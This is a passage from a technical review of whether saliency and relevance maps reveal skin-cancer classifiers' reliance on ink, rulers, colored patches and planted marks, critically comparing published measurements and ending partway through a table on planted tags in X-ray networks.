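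These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Tau measures how steadily accuracy changes, so a tau of -0.889 could describe a fall of two percentage points or thirty. Each group of images also contains all the images with less heat, so neighboring accuracies are nearly equal by construction. Even a running average of unrelated numbers often drifts steadily in one direction, so the reported P values (below 0.0001) are probably far too small. The team also grouped melanoma with seborrheic keratosis after seeing how much heat each class had on ink, and put nevi in the other group although they also had a lot in some of the analyses.

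Nobody removed the ink from these photographs, so the heat on the ink may have been high for some other reason that also made the lesion hard to diagnose. If the lesion was faint, for example, the ink might have been the most prominent thing in the picture. That would explain why accuracy fell but not why it rose for melanoma, so the most convincing part of the result is that accuracy changed in opposite directions.

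The team then plotted accuracy for all diagnoses together on the original collection, with one curve for each combination of map and summary. Two of the four curves did not slope downward, so in those cases heat on ink did not predict errors. The Grad-CAM curve that did not slope downward appears to be the one based on the hottest 2% of pixels. The table shows these results alongside the earlier comparison between networks.

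| Map | Summary | More variation between classes in the baseline network | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average heat | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Hottest 2% | Yes | No |
| Competitive gradient-times-input | Average heat | Yes, except for the class "Other" | No |
| Competitive gradient-times-input | Hottest 2% | No | Yes, best of the four |

The combination that predicted errors best was also the only one that failed to reflect the difference in training data. A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean the map failed, since opposite trends may partly cancel when melanomas are mixed with everything else. Still, these curves are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the relationship holds across methods and summaries. Only average Grad-CAM heat passed both checks. The team called the error curves preliminary because they came from a single split of the data.

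### What happened when only the ink was left

Pfau's team also tested the baseline and balanced networks without using maps. They replaced everything except the ink with the photograph's average color and checked whether the diagnosis changed. The baseline network gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the images. The balanced network switched to "Other", a class for rarer diagnoses, for 79% of them, so at most 21% of its predictions stayed the same.

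The 52% is less damning than it sounds. Every picture in this test contained ink, so a network that noticed only whether ink was present would have given nearly the same answer for all of them. It could still have matched perhaps 28% of its earlier predictions by chance if it always chose the most common class. The rest could come from the shape or position of the ink, or from the average color, which the edit preserved. The team also trained a fourth network on pictures of this kind. It was right only 28% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common class, so the details of the ink held almost no usable information about the diagnosis.

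The two networks' very different reactions to the same edit are better evidence, because they suggest that balancing the ink changed how the network used it. Their AUCs on ordinary photographs suggest the same, though they have no error margins. The baseline network had an AUC of 0.744 on inked photographs and 0.773 on uninked ones, while the balanced network had 0.746 and 0.744. Yet the change in the maps was not significant. Pfau's team warns that a bias might persist after saliency maps stop detecting it.

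### The same lesion with and without ink

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, had a better experiment available because they used Winkler's paired photographs of 130 lesions with and without ink. To make their network rely on ink, they took 35,574 ISIC images, removed the benign lesions that had ink, and added 20 altered copies of each inked cancer. The resulting EfficientNet-B3 had an AUC of 0.990 on the plain photographs and 0.902 on the inked ones. They trained a second network the same way with rulers, and its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.831 when they pasted rulers into the plain photographs.

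They then trained corrected versions. In the method that worked best for ink, a second output predicts from the network's internal features whether ink is present, and training adjusts those features to make ink harder to detect. The corrected network had an AUC of 0.957 on inked photographs.

This gave them almost everything needed to test saliency maps: a network that relied on ink, one that relied on it less, and matching photographs. But they made plain gradient maps and judged them only by eye. When ink was added to a photograph, fewer pixels lit up on the lesion, and "potentially more" lit up where the ink was. In the corrected network's map of the same inked photograph, the brightest pixels seemed to be back around the lesion. The paper doesn't describe any maps for rulers.

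These example pictures are still more useful than most, because sharp edges in the ink can't explain why two networks gave different maps for the same photograph. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei take the corrected network's map as a sign that it had learned not to use the ink, but their own measurements contradict this. Ink still lowered its AUC by 0.034, from 0.991 on plain photographs, which is more than a third of the original network's loss of 0.088.

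The researchers recommended trying Grad-CAM instead of plain gradients, which can saturate. They could also have calculated the heat on ink in all 130 pairs with the same photographs and networks, which would have been a much stronger test than changing the method.

### Why one team gave up on maps

Bissoto and colleagues tried Grad-CAM in their 2020 study of debiasing and found the maps too coarse. They also rejected guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, because it failed on their complex network, an Inception-v4. They published no scores for either method, so their experience doesn't establish a failure rate.

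They argued against occlusion without testing it. They expected that blurring part of an image would hardly affect a two-class classifier, and that a block of solid color could distort its output by introducing a pattern absent from its training data. The concern about solid blocks is well founded, since a block can resemble a colored patch. The concern about blurring is less convincing, because a two-class network can respond strongly to a small region.

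They turned to image retrieval instead. They picked a photograph with an artifact, extracted the network's internal features for every photograph in the dataset, and found the ones with the most similar features. If a query with ink mostly returned other photographs with ink, the network presumably represented ink. This is evidence only that the network detects artifacts, because the procedure doesn't test whether those features affect the diagnosis. The team also chose the queries by hand and judged the results by eye.

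The network trained on ordinary photographs seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether they came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. It did not group images by ink or dark corners. Networks trained with black boxes over the lesions grouped images mainly by the size and position of the box. One of them even grouped photographs with colored patches, although the patches weren't visible to it, because the lesions in those photographs were all in the left part of the frame.

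As the ovals show, even a higher-resolution map wouldn't reveal which feature of the highlighted area the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on oval outlines and a map highlights a curved line of ink, the map has the right location, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the classifier has learned to recognize ink. Removing the ink would change the score and seem to confirm that conclusion.

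Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, make a similar point with networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained two of the networks on pictures in which fur color indicated the species. LIME maps for these two networks highlighted the fur, but it was unclear how the maps differed from those of a network trained on ordinary pictures. Gradually changing the fur color and watching the output made the difference between the networks obvious.

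They used the same approach on skin classifiers, blending five colored patches into each of ten melanoma photographs. Across four network designs, the average change in output per step was about 9 to 500 times larger in networks trained on data that linked patches to nevi than in networks trained without patches. A ResNet18 trained on the linked data changed its diagnosis from melanoma to nevus. The networks trained without patches hardly reacted, unlike the retrained classifier in Nauta's study. Pairs of networks trained with and without the link would make good test cases for saliency maps, although ten photographs are too few to show that a control never reacts.

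### Grad-CAM pictures as evidence against bias

Researchers have also used Grad-CAM to argue that skin classifiers are less biased than critics think. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an EfficientNet-B3 and a ResNet-152 on versions of 57,964 ISIC images with one lesion feature hidden at a time, by making lesions symmetric, covering their borders, removing the color, or enlarging them all to the same size. Performance fell only slightly in most cases. With the borders covered, for example, the EfficientNet's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.961.

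The Grad-CAM maps highlighted plausible parts of the lesion. They highlighted the border when it was visible and an area of varied color when the border was covered. The team concluded that networks learn medically relevant features and that the evidence for strong bias in the ISIC data is inconsistent.

The pictures can't support much of that conclusion. They are selected examples, and the experiments hid features of lesions rather than ink or rulers. A network could use a lesion's border in one photograph and a ruler in another. Bolelli and colleagues acknowledge that readers may see what they expect in Grad-CAM maps and that the maps alone don't justify general conclusions, so they also rely on the measurements.

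One of those measurements is more relevant to artifacts than they seem to notice. To remove information about size, they cropped or padded each photograph so that the lesion filled 80% of it. They usually had to crop, which must have removed much of the background and many of the artifacts there. The EfficientNet's AUC rose slightly, to 0.972, and the ResNet's fell by only 0.002. A network evidently doesn't need most of the background to do well on these data. But they trained separate networks on the cropped and uncropped photographs, so we can't tell from this result whether the networks trained on uncropped photographs used the artifacts.

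They also challenge the finding that networks can diagnose cancer with the lesion hidden. Lesions that fill more of the frame are more often malignant, and size alone gave an AUC of 0.72 on their ISIC test images. When the boxes hiding the lesions covered at least 70% of the image, box size gave an AUC of only 0.62, while the networks in the original study reached 0.71. The two studies used different test images, so the gap is approximate, but size probably explains only part of the original result.

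Finally, they tested the networks on 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena. Rulers appeared in 7% of the images, ink in 1.9% and colored patches in none. The EfficientNet's AUC fell to 0.798. Reliance on artifacts could explain the drop, but so could differences in cameras and patients.

Two Grad-CAM comparisons reach opposite conclusions. *Med-CAM* (2026) describes Grad-CAM maps on HAM10000 that spread into background skin, fine hair and lighting artifacts, but this comes from a visual comparison with the paper's own method, so the examples may not be typical. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports that the hottest point fell on the lesion in 510 of 519 images, and infers that hair, gel and ruler marks did not draw the network's focus away from the lesion. However, that network was trained to outline lesions, so its maps would be expected to highlight them. The count also covers only one point per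 map, so a ruler could be almost as hot as the lesion in every image without changing the result.

### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Researchers have applied integrated gradients to skin classifiers, but mostly to see whether the maps mark the lesion. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024), plain gradient maps usually highlighted the lesion, often all of it, which made it hard to tell which features mattered. Integrated gradients gave more interpretable maps, though both methods did poorly on benign keratoses and vascular lesions. These are judgments of plausibility, like Aksoy's overlap scores. *CAMEO* is more relevant to rulers because it blanks out the corner where one often appears, in both its integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ maps. But this is a precaution and doesn't measure how strongly the maps highlighted the ruler.

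The masks for ISIC 2019 would allow a direct test of the predicted weakness of integrated gradients on dark ink. Wegley and colleagues found black, purple, green, red and blue ink. Comparing integrated gradients maps of the black marks under a black and a white baseline would show whether the method misses black ink or the classifier ignores it.

For occlusion, the nearest measured evidence concerns colored patches and uses LIME, which also works by hiding parts of the picture. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained a VGG16 on ISIC 2019 images and calculated how much of each patch lit up. They removed negative values from the map, rescaled it, and counted a pixel as lit if it exceeded a threshold $\alpha$:

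$$\text{WR} = \frac{|M_\alpha \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $M_\alpha$ is the set of lit pixels, $G$ is the patch mask, and WR stands for "wrong reason". The suggested threshold is the average value across all the test maps.

They repeated this after six versions of corrective training, three of which appear in the table. Some versions penalized the network when its heatmap highlighted the patches, and another added training images with altered patches. The paper abbreviates input gradients, a form of plain gradient map, to "IG", which usually means integrated gradients.

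| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy on patch-free images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 88.4% |
| Altered patches added | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 87.5% |

The scores in the first row depend partly on how much of the image a map highlights, so they don't show that LIME finds patches best. A map that highlighted the whole image would score 100%, and LIME highlights whole segments at a time. The scores also lack a comparison with the rest of the image. If 35% of all pixels exceeded the threshold, Grad-CAM's 35.2% on the patches would be no better than chance.

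The changes between rows are more informative but also ambiguous. Penalizing Grad-CAM heat almost eliminated it from the patches, but LIME still highlighted about a third of their area. Adding altered patches hardly changed any of the maps. Either that network still relied on patches, or it had stopped and the maps did not show it. Friedrich and colleagues measured accuracy only on photographs without patches, where no correction improved it. Inserting patches into malignant photographs, as Nauta's team did, would have been a better check.

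An experiment outside dermatology suggests that penalizing a map can change its appearance more than the network's behavior. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added clues to the right answer, such as a colored square in the corner. They then trained networks with several kinds of correction and tested them on images where the clues no longer helped. Training that directly constrained gradient maps raised the importance the maps gave to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This second method worked best for clues that could be cut out of the picture, as a ruler beside a lesion could be, and less well for a color cast over the whole image.

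## Does relevance propagation highlight artifacts, and does it track reliance?

Relevance propagation often assigns a large share of relevance to ink, rulers and colored patches, but that share is a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on them. In the clearest case, a correction made a network far less dependent on a planted mark, yet the share of relevance on the mark rose slightly. Most of the evidence comes from overlapping teams in Berlin that include one of the method's inventors, and several of their results are unfavorable to the method.

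### Sorting thousands of maps by similarity

Nobody can inspect a heat map for every photograph in ISIC 2019. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended a technique called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few from each. If a network recognizes some nevi from the mole and others from a colored patch, it should produce two kinds of map. The procedure has six steps:

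1. Choose one class and compute a relevance map for each of its images.
2. Compare the maps in pairs and link each one to the few that are most similar. The links form a graph, with the similarities in a table $S$.
3. Compute the graph's Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ holds each map's total similarity to its neighbors. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and closely linked maps get similar coordinates.
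4. Group the coordinates with an ordinary clustering algorithm.
5. Score how cleanly the groups separate, and inspect the classes with the highest scores first.
6. Look at the images in the most isolated groups and decide whether they share an artifact.

A person must do the last step because a distinct group may be harmless. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the two most distinct groups for "swimming trunks" showed ordinary swimming trunks. Only the third showed the problem, that the network also used men's bare upper bodies.

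Anders and colleagues tested the procedure with ten networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network they colored about 20% of the training images of one digit, then colored every test image to see whether the network had learned to use the color. Six networks had clearly separated maps, and five of those classified fewer than 30% of the colored test images correctly. The sixth, trained with colored 1s, was still fairly accurate on the colored images. The network trained with colored 8s often misclassified other colored digits as 8s, yet its maps hardly separated. So clustering found most of the reliance but missed some, even with an artifact this simple.

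On ISIC 2019, the team started from the colored patches, which were already a known problem. In later clustering for *Reveal to Revise*, images with patches formed an isolated cluster for a VGG-16 network, and the cluster broke up after the team trained the network to ignore patches. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found a cluster of images with patches among the nevi for a ResNet50, and clusters with ink and with reflections among the benign keratoses.

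Those groups came from relevance in a hidden layer, which the method computes on its way back to the pixels. When Pahde and colleagues clustered the pixel maps of melanomas instead, images with round black borders formed a group, but images with rulers, which had grouped together in the hidden layer, were scattered. The team concluded that rulers are too complex to detect in pixel maps, but the scatter may simply reflect where the rulers were. A ruler at the top of one photograph and a ruler at the left of another share almost no pixels, so the two maps look unrelated in a pixel-by-pixel comparison even if both mark the ruler perfectly. In the hidden layer, the team kept only the highest relevance in each channel, wherever it occurred, so position no longer mattered. The scatter therefore doesn't show that the individual pixel maps missed the rulers.

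Clustering on hidden layers can still miss an artifact. *Reveal to Revise* also studied networks that estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, where radiologists mark the side of the body with a lead letter "L". Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, so its size is a clue to the child's age. Clustering found no group for the letter, and the team discovered it by looking at what individual channels responded to.

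Rare artifacts may be harder still. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to label images in small, heavily biased datasets and found that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Ink could present both problems because it comes in many shapes and is rare in ISIC 2019.

### A map of the diagnosis or a map of the artifact

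Relevance propagation usually starts from the score for a diagnosis, but it can start from other quantities, and then the map means something else. To map an artifact, researchers first train a simple linear classifier to separate the hidden activations of images with the artifact from those without it. The weights of that classifier form a direction $h_l$ in layer $l$, known as a concept activation vector. The map then starts from

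$$R_l(x) = a_l(x) \circ h_l$$

where $a_l(x)$ holds the activations for image $x$ and $\circ$ multiplies them entry by entry. These values add up to the linear classifier's output, apart from a constant, and the usual rules carry them back to the pixels.

The resulting map shows where the network detects a ruler but doesn't show whether the diagnosis relies on the ruler. These networks detect rulers easily. In every layer Pahde and colleagues tested, such a direction separated images with rulers from those without at an AUC of at least 0.99.

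Concept relevance propagation, the extension by Achtibat and colleagues, starts from the diagnosis but passes relevance only through chosen channels, such as those that respond to rulers. Channels that contribute nothing to the diagnosis receive no relevance. A bright concept map is therefore better evidence of reliance than a bright artifact map, provided that rescaling has not made a tiny contribution look bright.

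A direction can also be used to test reliance without a saliency map. Anders and colleagues shifted the hidden activations in a late layer of a VGG-16 along its colored-patch direction. The average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and that of "nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The direction clearly affects the network's output, although a real patch might shift the activations less.

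### How much relevance falls on ink, patches and rulers

*Reveal to Revise* gives the most direct figures for skin images. The team measured the relevance fraction for three artifacts in a VGG-16 that classified 80.1% of the ISIC 2019 test images correctly. They also pasted artifacts cut from some photographs into others, which is a rough intervention test.

| Artifact | Share of relevance | Accuracy with artifact pasted in | Loss of accuracy |
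|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 18.4% | 71.8% | 8.3 points |
| Colored patch | 45.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 points |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 68.7% | 11.4 points |

The two measures rank the artifacts differently. Patches received about two and a half times as much relevance as ink but did about the same damage. Rulers did the most damage but received roughly half as much relevance as patches.

Some of the mismatch may come from the accuracy figures. The team acknowledges that a pasted object can hide part of the lesion, and this could lower accuracy even if the classifier doesn't rely on the object. Accuracy also understates reliance on patches, because a patch pushes the diagnosis toward "nevus", the largest class, and that diagnosis is still correct when the lesion is a nevus.

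The relevance figures also have problems, because the team made the artifact masks from relevance propagation maps instead of drawing them by hand. The same method therefore helped determine both where the artifact was and how much relevance fell on it. If relevance propagation favors the rim of a patch, for instance, it may do so in both maps, and the match will look better than it is. An artifact map can also cover part of the lesion. In examples from Anders and colleagues, the patch direction from an earlier layer partly marked the nevus, while the one from a later layer marked the patch precisely. A mask that included part of the nevus would count relevance there as relevance on the patch. The hand-traced ink masks that Wegley's team released for ISIC 2019 would avoid both problems.

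The paper describes no correction for area either, so patches may receive the most relevance partly because they are large.

The mismatch between relevance and reliance is starker in everyday photographs. Anders and colleagues found a watermark with high relevance in pictures of garbage trucks. When they pasted it into every validation image, the network's accuracy barely fell, which they called "somewhat surprising". The watermark may still have raised the "garbage truck" score, but not enough to change many predictions.

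### Relevance that stays when reliance falls

To test whether relevance tracks reliance, researchers need to change how much a network relies on an artifact and check whether the map changes too. *Reveal to Revise* did this by planting the words "Clever Hans" in 10% of the melanoma training images, at varying sizes, positions and angles. The team then added the text to every test image and measured how many the networks still classified correctly.

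They tried four corrections, and in each case retrained only the last dense layers, if anything. Two of the corrections penalize explanations. The other two belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which uses the artifact direction $h_l$ instead of a map:

$$a_l'(x) = a_l(x) + \gamma(x)\,h_l$$

In the augmentive version, a-ClArC, the team chose $\gamma(x)$ so that the later layers received the signal for text on every training image. The text was then useless for predicting the diagnosis, and the network learned to use other features through further training. The projective version, p-ClArC, removes the text signal from every image and needs no training.

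The table shows the uncorrected networks, a-ClArC, and RRR ("Right for the Right Reasons"), one of the methods that penalize explanations. Without the added text, the uncorrected networks classified 87% to 91% of the images correctly.

| Network | Correction | Share of relevance on text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% |
| VGG-16 | a-ClArC | 75.5% | 21.0% |
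| VGG-16 | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% |

Among the three uncorrected networks, those with more relevance on the text lost more accuracy. Faithful maps should show this pattern, but three networks of different designs are weak evidence.

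The a-ClArC results for EfficientNet-B0 are the main evidence that relevance propagation does not track reliance. Before the correction, adding the text lowered this network's accuracy by 60.6 points. Afterward it lowered accuracy by only 7.9 points, yet the share of relevance on the text went up, so someone who had only the maps would have concluded that the correction had failed.

One explanation is that the map is wrong about what the network computes. Another is that the map is right about the score but misleading about the diagnosis, because relevance propagation explains the score for one class, whereas the diagnosis depends on the differences between scores. The invented numbers below show how misleading such a map can be.

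| | Lesion's contribution | Text's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction: melanoma | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Before correction: nevus | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After correction: melanoma | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After correction: nevus | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before the correction, the text changes the diagnosis from nevus to melanoma and receives 4/6 of the relevance in the melanoma map. Afterward, it adds the same amount to both scores, so removing it would change neither the diagnosis nor the probabilities. It still receives 6/9 of the relevance in the nevus map, the same share as before. The real network could have done something similar. The team retrained only the dense layers, so the convolutional layers still detected the text exactly as before. The retraining also optimized only the probabilities, which don't change when every score rises equally.

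The relevance fraction may also hide cancellation if it ignores signs, because positive and negative relevance on the text then add up instead of canceling. The signs can matter a lot, as an example from Delzer and Bender shows. They trained a network to recognize smiling faces from photographs in which smiles usually came with a bold watermark. When an unsmiling face had the watermark, the watermark received negative relevance for "not smiling", which is correct for that network. Without the sign, the map would show only that the watermark mattered, not whether it counted for or against "not smiling".

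*Reveal to Revise* suggests that a-ClArC leaves relevance in place because it encourages alternative strategies instead of penalizing the artifact directly. This fits with the network still processing the text, but the reported figures aren't enough to tell the explanations apart. Propagating relevance from the difference between two class scores would help. In the invented example, the text would then get no relevance after the correction. The team could also remove the text from individual images and check whether all the class scores fall by the same amount.

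In the X-ray networks, the share of relevance on the planted text did not track how much accuracy fell when the text appeared in every image. The uncorrected EfficientNet-B0 had 69.1% of its relevance on the text and lost 21 points of accuracy. With the same kind of text, the VGG-16 had only 57.5% there but lost 67 points. Correcting the EfficientNet-B0 with a-ClArC cut the relevance on the text to 24.7%, but accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. On skin images, the same method and network design gave almost the opposite result.

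### Relevance that falls because training penalizes it

RRR lowered the relevance on the text in all three skin networks, but it trains the network to produce a cleaner explanation, so a cleaner map afterward is weak evidence of a real change. In its original form, it adds the following penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \left\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \circ M\right\|^2$$

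Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong diagnoses and $M$ is the artifact mask. The penalty is large if slightly changing the pixels inside the mask would change the loss. *Reveal to Revise* used a variant that measures how much of the predicted score's gradient falls inside the mask. CDEP, the method from Rieger's team, is similar but uses a different importance score, computed from the network's forward pass.

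A network can reduce such a penalty by ignoring the artifact, as researchers want, or by letting its response to the artifact saturate, which removes the gradient but not the reliance. Anders and colleagues object more broadly that penalizing explanations can't guarantee a change in what the network uses. They cite work in which researchers manipulated networks to produce arbitrary maps without changing the predictions.

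In the VGG-16 with planted text, RRR cut the share of relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, the lowest share in the table, but accuracy on images with text rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. The team attributes this to the text being too strong a signal for retraining the dense layers to overcome. In the ResNet-18, RRR cut the relevance by about half and more than doubled the accuracy, so that network did become less reliant on the text, a difference that is visible only in the accuracy figures.

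The team also used RRR to correct the original VGG-16 for ink, then patches, then rulers, and measured all three artifacts after each round.

| Artifacts penalized so far | Relevance on ink | Relevance on patches | Relevance on rulers | Accuracy with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 68.7% |
| Ink | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| Ink and patches | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 68.6% |
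| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 71.8% |

The ruler columns are the most useful because the team didn't penalize rulers until the last round. Before then, relevance on rulers had already fallen by almost a third, but accuracy on images with rulers had not improved. Penalizing rulers halved the remaining relevance and raised that accuracy by 3.2 points.

The result was different for patches. Although the first round penalized only ink, relevance on patches fell by 10.5 points and accuracy with patches rose from 71.5% to 72.6%. The team thinks the network probably uses some of the same features for ink and patches. The accuracy gain is small, but it is consistent with the drop in relevance.

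### A planted black border

Pahde and colleagues repeated the test with a planted artifact that looks much more like a dark corner, a black border that imitates the round view through a microscope. They added it to 20% of the melanoma training images in ISIC 2019. The trained networks relied heavily on the border. When every test image had it, the ResNet50 labeled 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, up from 2% without it.

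The corrections included RRR and two methods based on the artifact direction. RR-ClArC penalizes any change in the output when the hidden activations move along that direction. Reactive P-ClArC removes the direction from the activations only under certain conditions, such as when the image seems to contain the artifact. The table gives the RRR results for exact masks, which the team had because they inserted the border themselves.

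| Network | Correction | Share of relevance on border | Accuracy with border |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 55% | 28% |
| ResNet50 | RRR | 53% | 51% |
| ResNet50 | RR-ClArC | 42% | 76% |
| ResNet50 | Reactive P-ClArC | 42% | 60% |
| VGG16 | None | 45% | 25% |
| VGG16 | RRR | 5% | 73% |
| VGG16 | RR-ClArC | 28% | 64% |
| VGG16 | Reactive P-ClArC | 21% | 59% |

These results are more favorable to relevance propagation. Every correction raised accuracy and lowered the relevance on the border, so the map at least changed in the right direction. The size of the change is much less reliable. RR-ClArC cut the ResNet50's loss of accuracy by more than 80%, from 59 points to 10, while the relevance on the border fell by only about a quarter. Reactive P-ClArC left the same 42% of relevance on the border as RR-ClArC, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

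Part of the remaining relevance may reflect the size of the border. If the border covers at least 21% of the image, as dark corners around a full circle do, a uniform map would place at least 21% of its relevance there, well above the VGG16's 5% after RRR. A control model would give a better baseline, but the paper doesn't report relevance for one.

RRR also had very different effects on the two networks. In the ResNet50, it lowered the relevance by only 2 points, even though accuracy rose from 28% to 51%. RRR penalizes a gradient, and relevance evidently doesn't have to fall when the gradient does. In an experiment on heart recordings, RRR reduced the false alarms caused by planted noise from 43% to 32%, but the share of relevance on the noise rose from 48% to 57%.

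In the ResNet50's best layer, 55% of the relevance in the artifact maps fell on the black border, but the overlap (IoU) was only 0.16. The maps marked the border's inner edge and left the rest of it empty. By contrast, a ResNet50 reached an IoU of 0.68 for a timestamp planted in images of the digestive tract, so the method can outline a compact object fairly well.

Pahde and colleagues infer that the networks use only the edge of the border, which is plausible because convolutional filters respond strongly to edges and a uniform black area offers little else to detect. But their evidence is the maps themselves. Keeping a thin black ring and restoring the skin outside it could settle the matter. If the diagnosis stayed the same, the edge would be enough, and the low overlap would be due to the mask rather than the map.

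Measures based on the artifact direction have the same weakness as penalized maps. The team applied RR-ClArC to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. The network's sensitivity to the border direction fell from 1.47 to 0.00, as intended, but accuracy on images with the border rose only from 27% to 31%. The network had stopped responding to that one direction but was still using the border in some other way.

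## Can maps reveal unsuspected artifacts, and do they raise false alarms?

Saliency maps can help confirm that a classifier relies on an artifact someone already suspects. They are much worse at revealing one nobody has thought of, and they often mark visible artifacts that the classifier ignores. Most measurements come from X-rays and toy images, because researchers who study skin classifiers have rarely counted discoveries or false alarms.

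### Why confirming is easier than discovering

Saliency maps are harder to use for finding an artifact that nobody suspects, because the user has to come across the right photographs, look at the map for the right diagnosis, and recognize that a bright area is a problem. Someone who already suspects that a classifier uses ink can collect photographs with ink, compute maps for the diagnosis that ink should favor, measure the saliency inside an ink mask, and compare the result with that of a control model.

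Rare artifacts are easy to miss at the first step. Only about 2.5% of the ISIC 2019 training images contain ink, so a reviewer who opens 20 random maps has a 61% chance of seeing no ink, and one who opens 100 still has an 8% chance. Clustering relevance maps helps with the first step but not the last.

Searching saliency maps for unsuspected artifacts can also raise false alarms. Any network's maps may highlight a ruler, even one that doesn't rely on rulers, and a reviewer who notices the highlighting has no control model for comparison.

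### Planted marks in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps reveal unsuspected artifacts and whether they raise false alarms in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

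The team trained one set of networks on 12,282 hand X-rays in five age groups, another on 5,778 knee X-rays, and a third on images of ten dog breeds. In each case, the team planted a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as an artifact in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the letters "MGH" marked the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

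To check that a network used the artifact, the team took images without it that the network had not assigned to the marked class $j$. They added the artifact and counted how many images switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^+) = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x^-) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x^-$ is the image without the artifact, $x^+$ is the same image with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the artifact. Networks that scored below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class served as controls. Because this is an intervention test and the gap between the two groups is wide, the team knew whether each network relied on an artifact before looking at any map.

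They then compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM). If $E_r$ is a map from a network that relies on the artifact, $E_c$ is one from a control model, and $G$ is an ideal map that marks only the artifact, the measures are

$$\text{K-SSD} = \text{SSIM}\big(E_r(x^+), G\big), \qquad \text{CCM} = \text{SSIM}\big(E_r(x^-), E_c(x^-)\big)$$

$$\text{FAM} = \text{SSIM}\big(E_c(x^+), E_r(x^+)\big), \qquad \text{FAM-GT} = \text{SSIM}\big(E_c(x^+), G\big)$$

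K-SSD, the measure for known artifacts, should be high. The "cause for concern" measure, CCM, covers the case where a reviewer sees only images without the artifact. It should be low, because the reviewer won't notice a problem if the two networks' maps look alike. The false alarm measure, FAM, and its variant FAM-GT should also be low.

The table gives the results for the tag. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation passes back only positive values.

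| Images | Method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knees | Plain gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
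| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

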